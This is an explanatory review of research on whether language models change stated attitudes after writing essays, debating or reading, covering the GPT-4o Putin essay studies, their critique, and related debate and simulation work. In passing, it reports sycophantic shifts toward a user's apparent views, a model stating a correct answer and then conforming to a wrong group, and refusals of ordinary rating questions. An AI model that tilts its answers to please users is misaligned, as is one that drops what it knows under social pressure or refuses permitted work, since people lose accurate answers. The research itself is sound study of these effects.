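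People may have another reason to learn from their own actions. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* that habit, instinct and social norms shape human actions alongside deliberate reasoning, and contain useful information that such reasoning lacks. Someone who explains an action afterwards invents reasons for it, but may recover some of that information. A language model's quick answer might likewise draw on knowledge that its written reasoning misses. If so, the model could use the quick answer as evidence even when nothing has been removed from the transcript.

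### Chosen and assigned essays as evidence

An essay is evidence of its writer's attitude to the extent that people with that attitude are more likely to write it than people without it. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of this evidence. If half of a group supports rent control and the rest opposes it, a ratio of 9 means that someone who writes a supportive essay has a 90% chance of being a supporter. A ratio of 1 leaves the chance at 50%.

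Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, give a simple model of how circumstances affect the ratio. The probability $a$ that someone performs an action depends on the strength of the situation, $s$, and the person's disposition, $d$:

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = s + d$$

With no outside pressure, $s$ is 0. Set $d$ at 2 for supporters of rent control and −2 for opponents, and the formula gives these results for a supportive essay:

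| Pressure to write for rent control ($s$) | Supporters who write it | Opponents who write it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the writer is a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free choice) | 88% | 12% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 6 | 99.97% | 98% | 1.02 | 50% |

An essay is therefore good evidence when it was freely chosen, and almost no evidence when nearly everyone would write it on request. Experiments can show how close real assignments come to the bottom row. Walker and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Steven Sherman in which fewer than 70% of students complied with an instruction to write in favour of a controversial university policy. That compliance rate is lower than the one in the second row, where an essay is still some evidence.

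This changes how to interpret the Castro experiment, in which readers drew some conclusion about writers' views from essays that an exam question had assigned. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated it in 1995 and also asked readers how likely various people were to write such an essay. The readers' conclusions followed logically from their own estimates, though they may have been wrong about how many people comply with such an assignment.

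Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, sets out two conditions under which an assigned essay gives no evidence of its writer's attitude. The sides must be assigned without regard to the writers' attitudes, and the assignment must be equally compelling whatever a writer thinks. Random assignment meets the first condition. The second can fail even if everyone complies, because writers may compromise between the assigned position and their own. Jennings places attitudes and essays on a scale from negative (against) to positive (for). Under moderate pressure to write at +2, an opponent at −2 produces something near 0, while a supporter writes at +2, so a lukewarm essay in favour is a sign that its writer is opposed.

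Language models usually write whatever ordinary persuasive essay the user requests, so an assigned essay is weak evidence of what the model believes. A model that inferred its attitude from its essays in a reasonable way should hardly change its view after writing one, unless it had refused, hedged or written with obvious reluctance. It could change its view more after freely choosing a side, but only if the choice reflected a lasting disposition. If the model picks the supportive side in 98 of 100 fresh contexts, the essay reflects such a disposition, but if it picks that side in only 55, the choice is nearly random.

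A model that can already read its attitude from its weights learns nothing even from an essay it freely chose to write, just as the calibrated model learned nothing from seeing its own A. Bem limited his theory to cases where the internal signs of an attitude are weak or ambiguous, and in those cases a person or a model could reasonably learn from the essay. A large shift after an assigned essay would be evidence against careful self-inference, and for either the pull of the text or a poor inference that ignores the assignment.

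### Simulated participants

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, April 2026) turns theories of attitude change into simulations. Each simulated participant is a fictional person with a name and invented memories. Gemma 2, a language model from 2024, writes what the person thinks and does, and a component called the Game Master describes the consequences.

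Gemma 2 plays a participant and answers a series of questions based on one of the theories before the participant acts. For Festinger's theory, it lists the participant's attitudes and beliefs, looks for conflicts with their behaviour, and picks a way to resolve any serious one. A version based on Elliot Aronson's theory considers only conflicts that threaten the participant's view of themselves as moral or competent. For Bem's theory, Gemma 2 summarises the participant's situation and recent actions, then answers what kind of person they are, what kind of situation this is, and what such a person would do. This is a loose version of Bem, because none of the three questions covers whether the situation explains the behaviour. In a baseline version, Gemma 2 plays the participant without these steps.

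The simulations covered three classic experiments, with 50 runs per condition. In the peg-turning experiment, Matyas and colleagues raised the payments from one and twenty dollars to five and two hundred. These were the average enjoyment ratings, from −5 to +5:

| Condition | Students in 1959 | Festinger version | Aronson version | Bem version | No theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
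| Large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

All three theory versions reproduced the human pattern of greater enjoyment after the small payment, and the baseline did not. In the second experiment, participants rated a product more highly after choosing it over one they had liked about as much. Ratings rose by 1.18 to 1.55 points in the theory versions, compared with 0.86 in the original study and 0.20 in the baseline. In the third, participants expected to have to eat a worm and then received the option of measuring it instead. In the original study, 80% ate it anyway, compared with 60% to 86% of simulated participants in the theory versions and none in the baseline.

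Matyas and colleagues' ratings for the peg-turning task suggest some attitude change in the baseline, although the paper describes the baseline as showing none. Baseline participants who had agreed to call the task enjoyable rated it 0.75 to 0.93 points higher than those who had agreed only to describe it. The size of the payment made little difference. A general context effect would produce that pattern, although being paid at all could have produced it too.

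Matyas and colleagues had to adjust their simulations considerably to reproduce the human patterns. The simulated participants at first treated peg-turning as meditation or a test of concentration, so the researchers inserted a memory of finding it tedious. They also repeatedly told participants that five dollars was very little and two hundred a lot, because participants were helping the stressed experimenter out of kindness whatever the pay. Some participants objected to the product study on anti-capitalist grounds, and others raised animal welfare or research ethics concerns about the worm. The researchers kept adjusting the theory versions until these reproduced the known results, so the match with human data cannot also count as a test of the theories. They claim only that these mechanisms are sufficient to produce the effects under the conditions they built.

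The simulations also provide very little evidence of what Gemma 2 itself believes. When Priya, one of the fictional participants, rates the peg task, her rating is Gemma 2's prediction of what she would say, given memories and reasoning steps that the researchers supplied. If she comes to like the task, that shows nothing about Gemma 2's own attitude to it. Matyas and colleagues make the same distinction, and contrast their work with studies of the language model itself.

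The results still bear on consistency imitation because they show that a language model can produce the human pattern when playing a character. The same pattern in a model's own voice would therefore not by itself establish self-inference. But the baseline version, which also played a human participant, didn't reproduce the payment effect. Familiarity with how people behave was not enough to produce that effect, at least in this small model from 2024.

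## Attitude change after GPT-4o writes an essay

Matyas and colleagues wrote names, memories and opinions for their simulated characters, whereas Lehr and colleagues had earlier run an induced-compliance experiment on a language model answering as itself. In October 2024, Lehr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then rate him. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their two studies in 2025. The studies are probably the closest test yet of Bem's idea on a language model, because the second also varied whether GPT-4o was given an apparent choice of which side to argue.

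### The essays and the ratings

The researchers typed their prompts into ChatGPT's web interface with its memory feature turned off. In their first message, they told GPT-4o that they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted essays presenting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They said it could "freely choose which type of essay to write," but that they already had a few essays against Putin and needed more in his favour. They ended by asking for about 600 words arguing one side or the other. Another version of the message swapped the two sides, and in a control version GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

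The next message introduced an "unrelated task". It asked GPT-4o to assess Putin using its knowledge of world leaders and events, and added, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task". The researchers wanted GPT-4o's "true perceptions", and they included this instruction to reduce sycophancy, since a request for a flattering essay might suggest that the user admires Putin.

GPT-4o then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation by editing the previous question and running the prompt again. The model's context therefore always included the essay but none of its other ratings.

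The first study had 150 conversations, 50 for each type of essay. These were the average ratings, where 4 is neutral and higher is more favourable:

| Question | After an essay for Putin | After the control essay | After an essay against Putin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 4.71 | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| Effect on Russia | 4.57 | 3.03 | 2.44 |
| Economic policies | 5.23 | 4.67 | 4.07 |
| Vision | 5.16 | 5.05 | 4.44 |

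Every rating moved in the direction of the essay, despite the instruction to ignore it. Only the rise in the vision rating after a favourable essay was too small to distinguish from chance. When Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score, favourable essays raised it by d = 2.16 relative to the control essay and hostile essays lowered it by d = 1.80.

These effect sizes are much larger than the human average of 0.81, but the two are hard to compare because d depends on the spread of scores. Human participants bring different opinions to an experiment, whereas fifty conversations with GPT-4o are samples from much the same model, given nearly the same text, so their scores lie close together. In a small pilot about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, every rating after a freely chosen favourable essay was 5 and every rating in the matching control group was 4, so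 there was no spread and d could not be calculated. Another pilot produced a d of 18.8 from a difference of 2.9 points.

How far the ratings moved along the scale is a fairer comparison than effect size. In the 2024 human replication, arguing for higher tuition fees moved students by about 6% of the scale's range. Writing a favourable essay moved GPT-4o by about 13% of the range on Putin's leadership, 26% on his effect on Russia, 9% on his economic policies and 2% on his vision. GPT-4o therefore moved further than the students on three of the four questions, but the gap was much smaller than the gap in effect sizes. The topics also differ, since nearly all the students opposed the fee rise, while GPT-4o's control ratings of Putin were mostly within a point of neutral.

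Festinger's theory doesn't fit half of the result well, because GPT-4o's control ratings of Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia were already slightly below neutral. An essay against him didn't contradict either view, yet writing one lowered both ratings further. A person who argues for something they already lean towards has no conflict to resolve. Bem's theory explains this half better, since people can also infer a stronger attitude from behaviour that agrees with a weak one. A general context effect would produce the same shift without any such inference.

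The shift lasts only as long as the essay remains in the context. Writing the essay did not change GPT-4o's weights or any attitude stored in them, so the model would have given its usual ratings again in a fresh context. Lehr and colleagues use "attitude change" to describe a change in what the model reports within one conversation.

### Adding a choice

Lehr and colleagues recognised that a favourable essay might lead to favourable ratings simply because the model continues in the tone of the preceding text. They call this a "context window effect", after the stretch of text a model can take in at once, and reasoned that it shouldn't depend on whether the model had chosen which essay to write. Their second study therefore repeated the first with 900 conversations and varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. Half of the conversations used the original wording. In the other half, the researchers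 told GPT-4o that it "must" write for one side, and the message for the favourable essay ended, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

The combined scores below have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all conversations. Each group has 150 conversations.

| Essay | No choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
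| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Choice widened the gap by 0.56, more than six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the gap was already 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice, which is 76% of the gap when it had one.

Measured against the control groups, choice added about as much to the effect of a favourable essay (0.29) as to that of a hostile one (0.27). Without that comparison, the effects look less even, because the free-choice wording also went with slightly higher ratings after the control essay. Choice raised the score by 0.40 after favourable essays and lowered it by 0.17 after hostile ones.

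The effect of choice was less consistent across the individual ratings. Choice strengthened the essay's effect on the leadership rating whether the essay was favourable or hostile. It strengthened the effect on the Russia rating only after favourable essays and on the economic rating only after hostile ones, and it had no clear influence on the vision rating. On the original seven-point scale, the gap between favourable and hostile essays was 0.98 points for leadership without a choice and 1.46 with one. For the effect on Russia, it was 1.53 without a choice and 2.08 with one. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, an interview with two of the researchers, gives the two free-choice gaps as 1.5 and 2 points. Readers could easily mistake these figures for the effect of choice, but at least two thirds of each gap also appeared when GPT-4o was following an order.

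### Whether the essays themselves differed

Free choice might have led GPT-4o to write better essays, which then had more influence on its ratings. To check, Lehr and colleagues had a second model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin. It estimated the author's opinion of Putin and scored how favourably the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying its argument would be to a reader who already agreed. The researchers had planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but they replaced that question because Claude 3.5 consistently refused to call the favourable essays persuasive in a pilot.

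The essays differed only slightly depending on whether GPT-4o had a choice. Favourable essays scored 6.41 out of 7 for their portrayal of Putin with a choice and 6.28 without one. Adjusting for all four essay scores reduced the effect of choice from 0.56 to 0.53.

This makes a large difference in quality unlikely. But average clarity scores were around 6.9 out of 7 in every group, leaving little room for a difference, and four scores cannot capture everything in a 600-word essay that might influence a later rating. For example, an essay with more economic statistics might raise the economic rating without being clearer. A stricter test could use prefilled turns to place the essays GPT-4o wrote without a choice after the free-choice message, and the freely chosen essays after the no-choice message. Each instruction would then precede the same set of essays, and any remaining effect of choice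 would have to come from the instruction.

### From a choice effect to an analogue of a self

Lehr and colleagues conclude from the choice effect that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self". They argue that every major theory of these effects involves the self. A person who writes under orders can attribute the essay to the order, but a person who believes they chose freely has to reconcile it with their own views. They reason that if GPT-4o's ratings also depend on choice, there must be an agent that did the choosing, "at least as a point of cognitive reference".

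They also say the results do not show that GPT-4o is conscious, has free will, or experiences dissonance as people do. They think the most likely explanation is "emergent mimicry" of human characteristics, and they accept that the attitude shift that occurs without choice may be a context effect. The analogue of a self is therefore a pattern in the model's answers that resembles a pattern in people, and the explanation they favour is close to consistency imitation.

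Even this limited conclusion doesn't follow from the choice effect, because sensitivity to choice does not require a self. Jones and Harris's readers judged a stranger's essay on Castro, and they too drew weaker conclusions about the writer's views when an exam question had set the side. They only needed to distinguish writers who chose their side from writers who didn't. GPT-4o could judge the assistant in the transcript the same way, as it would any other writer, and then give the ratings that such a writer would probably give. Evidence for something like a self would have to show that GPT-4o treats an essay in its own turn differently from the same essay by another writer who had the same choice.

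Neither paper compares how much removing the choice reduced the effect, but the results allow a rough comparison. In the readers' estimates, it halved the gap between pro-Castro and anti-Castro essays. In GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, it cut the gap by about a quarter. In the 2024 replication, where people rated their own attitudes, it made almost no difference. The reduction for GPT-4o therefore falls between those for human readers and human writers. This is consistent with Bem's view that people judge themselves as observers do, but equally consistent with GPT-4o having learned how observers judge others. The comparison is rough because the readers estimated a writer's attitude while GPT-4o rated Putin himself, and because an exam question puts less pressure on the writer than "I insist".

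GPT-4o apparently wrote for whichever side the researchers said they needed, so careful self-inference would have produced a much smaller shift. In the free-choice group that was asked for favourable essays, Claude 3.5's estimates of the writer's opinion averaged 6.55 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A single hostile essay among the 150 would have made that spread noticeably larger. The "free" choice was therefore hardly more informative about GPT-4o's attitude than following an order. If GPT-4o was inferring its opinion from its essay, it did so badly, by taking the words "freely choose" at face value and ignoring the request that followed them.

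People in these experiments may make the same mistake. Researchers design the standard free-choice instruction so that nearly everyone agrees to write the essay but still feels they could have declined. A model might have learned this mistake from human text or might make it for other reasons, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

### The essay's author

In August 2025, the same journal published an objection by Cummins, Elson and Hussey, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that Lehr and colleagues were wrong to treat the context window as a rival explanation, because everything a language model produces depends on its context. That includes any effect of choice, since the instruction that grants or denies the choice is part of the context. They ask instead why this wording has this effect. Models often respond strongly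 to small, arbitrary changes in a prompt, such as its formatting, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the choice effect is anything more.

They also repeated the first Putin study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user's message supplying it in others. One experiment used the ChatGPT interface and another used OpenAI's programming interface, which developers use to send text to the model directly. The third put the whole exchange into a single message, with each part tagged as coming from the user or the model. In all three, favourable essays led to more favourable ratings than hostile ones, whether GPT-4o or the user had supplied the essay.

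Essays changed GPT-4o's ratings even when it had not written them, which is strong evidence for a general context effect. The basic shift in the first Putin study therefore cannot by itself show that the model was drawing conclusions from its own behaviour. A general context effect also fits the second study, where most of the shift appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write.

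Cummins and colleagues go further and deny that the model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. They reason that all text in the context can influence the output, whoever wrote it. This doesn't follow, because the context also contains labels that mark each turn, and developers train models to respond differently to text under different labels. An essay can shift the ratings under both labels but shift them more under one, so an effect in every condition doesn't show that the model treats the two the same. Testing that requires comparing the sizes of the shifts. Kumaran and colleagues addressed authorship more directly, for factual questions, with a control experiment that attributed a first answer to another model.

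Sycophancy complicates even the comparison between an essay in the user's message and one in the model's own turn. A user who pastes in 600 words of praise for Putin may seem to admire him, and the model's answers may shift toward that apparent view. The two essays could therefore produce equal shifts for different reasons.

The experiments by Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so they do not explain the remaining quarter of the effect. Human readers also shift their opinions towards an essay's position, and Festinger and Carlsmith cited experiments in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who only heard one. Finding that an essay persuades its readers therefore doesn't rule out an additional effect on its writer.

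The original team, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), responded in the same journal with *Reply to Cummins et al*. They reject the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as a person, pointing out that they had described its behaviour as mimicry and denied that it implied sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. To overturn the objection, such data would need to show that an essay's effect depends on who wrote it, for example that GPT-4o's own essay changes its ratings more than the same essay from a user does.

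The most useful experiment would vary both who wrote the essay and whether the writer chose the side. GPT-4o would read one favourable essay by a stranger who chose the side and another by a stranger who was assigned it. If its ratings differed by about as much as they do after its own chosen and assigned essays, the choice effect would come from a general rule it applies to all writers. If choice mattered only for its own essays, the case for contextual self-inference would be much stronger, although a model imitating human consistency might show the same difference.

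### What else the choice wording changes

The free-choice message and the order differ in more than how much choice they give. The free-choice message gives a reason for wanting the essay, mentions both sides in its final request, and sounds like it comes from a neutral researcher. The order gives no reason for wanting the assigned side, names that side three times, and uses the words "must" and "I insist". Any of these features could cause a difference in ratings.

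The result contradicts two simple versions of this objection. If favourable words in the prompt were raising the ratings, the order for a favourable essay should have had the larger effect, because it contains more of them. If GPT-4o were adjusting its ratings to suit the user, insistence should have increased the shift, since a user who demands praise for Putin seems more likely to admire him. The forceful tone could still have made GPT-4o's ratings more cautious, as developers often train models to be cautious with users who press them on political subjects.

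Lehr and colleagues also report twelve pilot studies, which help somewhat here. The table shows five pilots with different wordings and the second main study. The last column gives the gap between favourable and hostile essays without choice as a percentage of the gap with choice, so a lower figure means that choice mattered more. The rows about the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, use points on the seven-point scale and the others use standardised scores, so the percentages are easier to compare than the gaps.

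| Version of the experiment | Gap without choice | Gap with choice | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, basic wording | 2.18 | 2.35 | 93% |
| Xi, GPT-4o also asked to confirm that it had or hadn't chosen | 1.03 | 1.95 | 53% |
| Putin, no instruction to ignore the essay | 1.75 | 2.01 | 87% |
| Putin, with that instruction | 1.50 | 2.36 | 63% |
| Putin, programming interface, order | 1.25 | 2.15 | 58% |
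| Putin, programming interface, random assignment | 1.64 | 2.15 | 76% |
| Putin, second main study | 1.76 | 2.32 | 76% |

Each pilot in the table had only about 20 conversations per group, so the percentages are imprecise. They still suggest that the effect of choice depends heavily on the surrounding words.

In the pilots about Xi, the added question increased the effect of choice mainly by weakening the effect of the assigned essays. When GPT-4o had to confirm that it had not chosen to write the essay, the gap fell from 2.18 points to 1.03. This drop is expected if the model discounts an essay once it has an outside explanation for writing it. But GPT-4o may also have taken the question as a hint that the essay should not count, and the researchers slightly changed the rating question at the same time to encourage answers in half points.

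In the random-assignment pilot, by contrast, the gap was 1.64 when the message said that GPT-4o had been randomly assigned a side, compared with 1.25 after an order and 2.15 after a free choice. Random assignment is the strongest reason not to infer a writer's beliefs from an essay, yet GPT-4o's ratings moved more after random assignment than after an order. The samples are small, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the tone of "I insist" accounts for over two fifths of the apparent choice effect in that pilot.

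Another result from the same pilot is even harder to reconcile with self-inference. In a separate branch of each conversation, the researchers again asked GPT-4o to acknowledge whether it had chosen freely. Through the programming interface, it often replied that it had not, even after the free-choice message. Lehr and colleagues point out that these denials were partly correct and should have weakened the effect. But the gap after the free-choice message was 2.22 in this branch and 2.15 without the question, while orders still produced a much smaller gap of 1.28. If the effect of the free-choice wording came from GPT-4o regarding the essay as freely chosen, the denials should have reduced it.

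Lehr and colleagues had expected choice to make no difference, but it did in their first two pilots. The next two were inconclusive, and the researchers then tried several changes to the wording before settling on the version that showed the effect most clearly. They preregistered the second main study on 21 October 2024, before collecting its data, which protects it against selective analysis. But the study shows only that choice matters under one wording, which they had picked because it worked well in a pilot.

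Some of the variation may have come from ChatGPT. The researchers noticed that it rated Putin lower in some accounts than in others on the same day, and guessed that OpenAI was testing several versions at once. To control for this, they ran one conversation from every group in the same account on the same day. They would have preferred to use the API, but GPT-4o refused to answer at least one question in every conversation they ran there for the no-choice control group.

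### Whether GPT-4o recognised the experiment

Induced compliance is one of the best-known experiments in psychology, and GPT-4o's training text presumably contains many descriptions of it. The free-choice message also follows the standard wording used with people. GPT-4o might therefore have reproduced the textbook result, whether or not it identified the experiment. In the Harvard interview, Steven Lehr calls the choice effect surprising because "Nothing in the literature says this should be happening". Studies of people had reported the effect for decades, so his statement is true only of the literature on language models.

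In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026), Bose tested this kind of explanation on other classic experiments. Some prompts named the experiment and others presented the same task as routine. Bose also compared the textbook version of each task with one that had the same structure but invented content, so that a model could not repeat a memorised example. The study covered conformity to a group, anchoring on an irrelevant number, the framing of gains and losses, sunk costs, and favouritism towards an arbitrary group, but not induced compliance.

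The clearest result came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of a line after several others give the same wrong answer. Human participants go along with the group in about 37% of trials. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83% of trials on the textbook task and in 39% with invented content. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then followed the group. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case.

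A model can therefore produce a famous human result on request while showing no sign of the underlying tendency. It may do so because it recognizes the experiment, but Bose notes that the phrase "Asch conformity experiment" also comes close to telling the model what to do. Naming the experiment made no difference to anchoring. The model gpt-oss-120B showed no anchoring when it knew the relevant fact and almost complete anchoring when the quantity was invented. Anchoring may have been reasonable in the second case, since the anchor was the only information available.

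Bose's most relevant finding for the Putin studies is that the textbook version of Asch's task had no effect until the prompt named the experiment. Lehr and colleagues never named theirs. They mentioned a future study, but only as the reason they needed essays. If GPT-4o behaves like Bose's models, a familiar procedure alone would not have produced the textbook result. But that is a large assumption, since a prompt can lead to imitation in one experiment and not in another, and the three models Bose tested differed sharply from one another.

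Textbooks usually report little or no attitude change when people have no choice, but GPT-4o still showed three quarters of its full shift in that condition. Imitation of textbook results cannot explain this shift, though a general context effect can. Imitation could still explain the extra shift after a free choice.

Bose's method would be easy to apply here. A researcher could have the model write about an invented leader of an invented country, with a page of facts on both sides, so that the model had no earlier opinion to draw on. In another version, the researcher could falsely tell the model that psychologists have found more attitude change after orders than after free choices. If the choice effect then reversed, the model would be following text about how people behave. If the effect stayed the same, that explanation would be much weaker.

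Matyas and colleagues mention another human finding that could serve as a test. When people have a chance to affirm an important personal value before the attitude question, the usual change is much smaller or disappears. If the change in GPT-4o were a general context effect, there would be no obvious reason for a paragraph about honesty or friendship to weaken the influence of an essay on Putin, except that any extra text might be distracting. A neutral paragraph of the same length could control for that. This finding is also in the training text, but it is less well known than the effect of choice.

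As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Putin studies on a newer model. Lehr and colleagues suspected that an unannounced update to GPT-4o had weakened the choice effect between their early pilots, so their figures may not apply to later models. Newer models could also provide better evidence, because researchers can often choose whether a model's earlier reasoning stays in the context. If a model reasons that it is writing in Putin's favour only because the user needs such essays, its ratings should move less when it can still read that reasoning than when it can read only the essay.

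## Belief change after debates, long discussions and reading

When GPT-4o rated Putin after writing an essay about him, most of the text in its context supported the same view of him. In a debate, the context contains the model's arguments for one side and its opponent's for the other. A model that becomes more confident in its own side may have inferred that confidence from the case it argued, but a model that ends up agreeing with its opponent cannot have inferred its new view that way. When a model only reads, it has no earlier argument of its own from which to infer a belief.

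### Models that argue for their own view

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models from 2025 a question, gave them a long task, and then asked again with the task still in the context. For the debates, they paired models from different developers and chose 30 moral dilemmas and 30 possibly unsafe requests on which the two disagreed. Each model knew that the other held the opposite view and had ten rounds to argue for its own. One dilemma was whether a city should let a performance go ahead when the street artists had no permits for loudspeakers or projections.

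After the debates, GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9% and gpt-oss-120B in 24.4%. Each model had set out to defend its original answer, so if it had treated its own arguments as evidence of its beliefs, it should have kept that answer. The other model's arguments are a more likely cause of the switches. But a model can also concede points during ten rounds. If GPT-5 wrote in round six that its opponent was right, that concession might also have influenced its final answer, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the opponent's argument.

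In a related experiment, Geng and colleagues told only one model to change the other's mind, using a particular technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. GPT-5 switched sides in 61% to 73% of these conversations, depending on the technique, more often than in the debates. Arguing for its own view in the debates may have helped GPT-5 keep it. But the other models' results don't support this explanation, since DeepSeek V3.1 switched slightly less often than in the debates and the other two showed no consistent difference.

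Some of the switches may also have been reasonable, since a model that hears a good reason not to answer a request should reconsider. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the unsafe requests, and Geng and colleagues think this made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful.

### How often models switch without a debate

Some switches would have happened without a debate. A model that chooses one side of a dilemma in 70% of fresh contexts will contradict itself 42% of the time when asked twice in separate contexts. Choosing questions on which two models disagree can make such switches more common, because it favours questions on which one model gave an answer it rarely gives. Geng and colleagues' main results include no control in which models answered twice without a discussion.

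The models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and these ratings have a similar problem. If $y_1$ is the rating before the debate and $y_2$ the rating after it, Geng and colleagues calculate

$$s\,(y_2 - y_1), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y_1 < 50 \\ -1 & \text{if } y_1 > 50 \end{cases}$$

so that a positive score means movement away from the model's original side. Suppose a model answers 40 half the time and 80 the other half, whatever is in its context. After an 80, its next rating will be 60 on average, which counts as +20. After a 40, its next rating will also be 60 on average, which again counts as +20. The model would appear to have moved 20 points although the debate had no effect on it. In the actual debates, the four models' average scores were between 13 and 29. Real ratings probably vary less than in this invented example, but without a control it is hard to know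 how much of each score to subtract.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found much less change. Across six settings, models ended the debate with their original option in 92% to 97% of cases. Even when the experimenters instructed a model to oppose whatever the previous one had said, the model that received the opposing argument switched only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. Geng and colleagues deliberately chose disputed questions, which probably partly explains why they found more change. The amount of change also depends on the model. In four-round group debates on one set of questions in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), Phi-4 and Llama-3.3 changed their beliefs fairly often, while GPT-4o-mini almost never did.

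The 2026 debates also show that whether debate appears to weaken a model's view can depend on how researchers measure belief. After an ordinary debate, Qwen3.8-27B's rating of its earlier position fell slightly, from 6.76 to 6.26, but the probability it gave to the option it had chosen rose by 4.8 percentage points. After a debate with an opponent instructed to disagree, both measures fell, the rating to 5.54 and the probability by 2.5 percentage points.

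### Arguing an assigned side

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned the sides instead. Ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, and before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

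In three further sets of 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself. The prompt told it that its opponent was equally capable. In one set, it also told the model that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another both sides could see the bets. These were the average bets:

| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
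| A copy of itself | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with the 50% chance stated | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| A copy, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Every debate has one winner, so well-calibrated bets would average 50%. The models started above that in every set except the one that stated the odds, and their confidence rose in all four sets. The last rise in the set with stated odds, from 55.8% to 57.1%, is small enough to be due to chance. Human college debaters are also overconfident. In one study, they put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

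In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% confident that they would win. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible. That is too strong, because each model had seen its own final speech but not its opponent's, so two debaters who had each just given an excellent speech could both have good reason for confidence. But this cannot explain why the average confidence over all debates was 83%.

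The models seem to have become more confident because they gave their own speeches more weight than their opponent's. When a model placed its first bet, it had seen one speech for its side and none against. The count was two to one at its second bet and three to two at its third. Its side was always one speech ahead, so its confidence would have stayed level if every speech had moved it equally towards the side that speech supported. Instead, confidence rose by about 11 points when a model debated a copy of itself, and a difference in ability cannot explain that rise.

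The models may have become more confident because they favour their own words, but the design doesn't separate who wrote a speech from which side it supported. All of a model's speeches supported the side it had been told to defend. The final speech also had to compare the two cases, so the model had presumably just written that its own was stronger when it placed its last bet. Such a passage could raise the bet no matter who wrote it. An experimenter could test for self-inference by attributing the speeches for the model's side to another debater and checking whether the model's confidence rose as much.

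Changing the instructions also changed how much the models' confidence rose. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think about why their opponent might win, confidence rose by only 3 points. When they falsely told models that their opponent, a copy of the same model, was a highly skilled debater, it rose by 6.7 points. The models wrote the same number of speeches in each case, so the amount of their own text in the context cannot be the only factor.

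Prasad and Nguyen measured confidence in winning, not belief in the motion, and a barrister can expect to win a case without believing the client. The models also placed no bet before the opening speech, so the experiment cannot show how much of their initial 72.9% confidence came from writing that speech. A closer counterpart to the essay experiment would ask the model for its view of the motion before it learned its side and again after its last speech.

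### Reading and research

Geng and colleagues also had six models read political texts on 14 topics, half leaning conservative and half progressive. Each topic had up to 80,000 words of material. Before and after reading, the models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and nuclear energy. In a separate research task, the models searched the web for information about a text and summarised what they found.

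Geng's AIhub summary, *The malleable mind* (2026), describes Grok 4 as "trained on" conservative philosophy, but the texts were only in its context and its weights did not change. The table gives the percentage of survey answers that changed and the percentage of actions that changed in matching tasks.

| Model | Answers after reading | Answers after research | Actions after reading | Actions after research |
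|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

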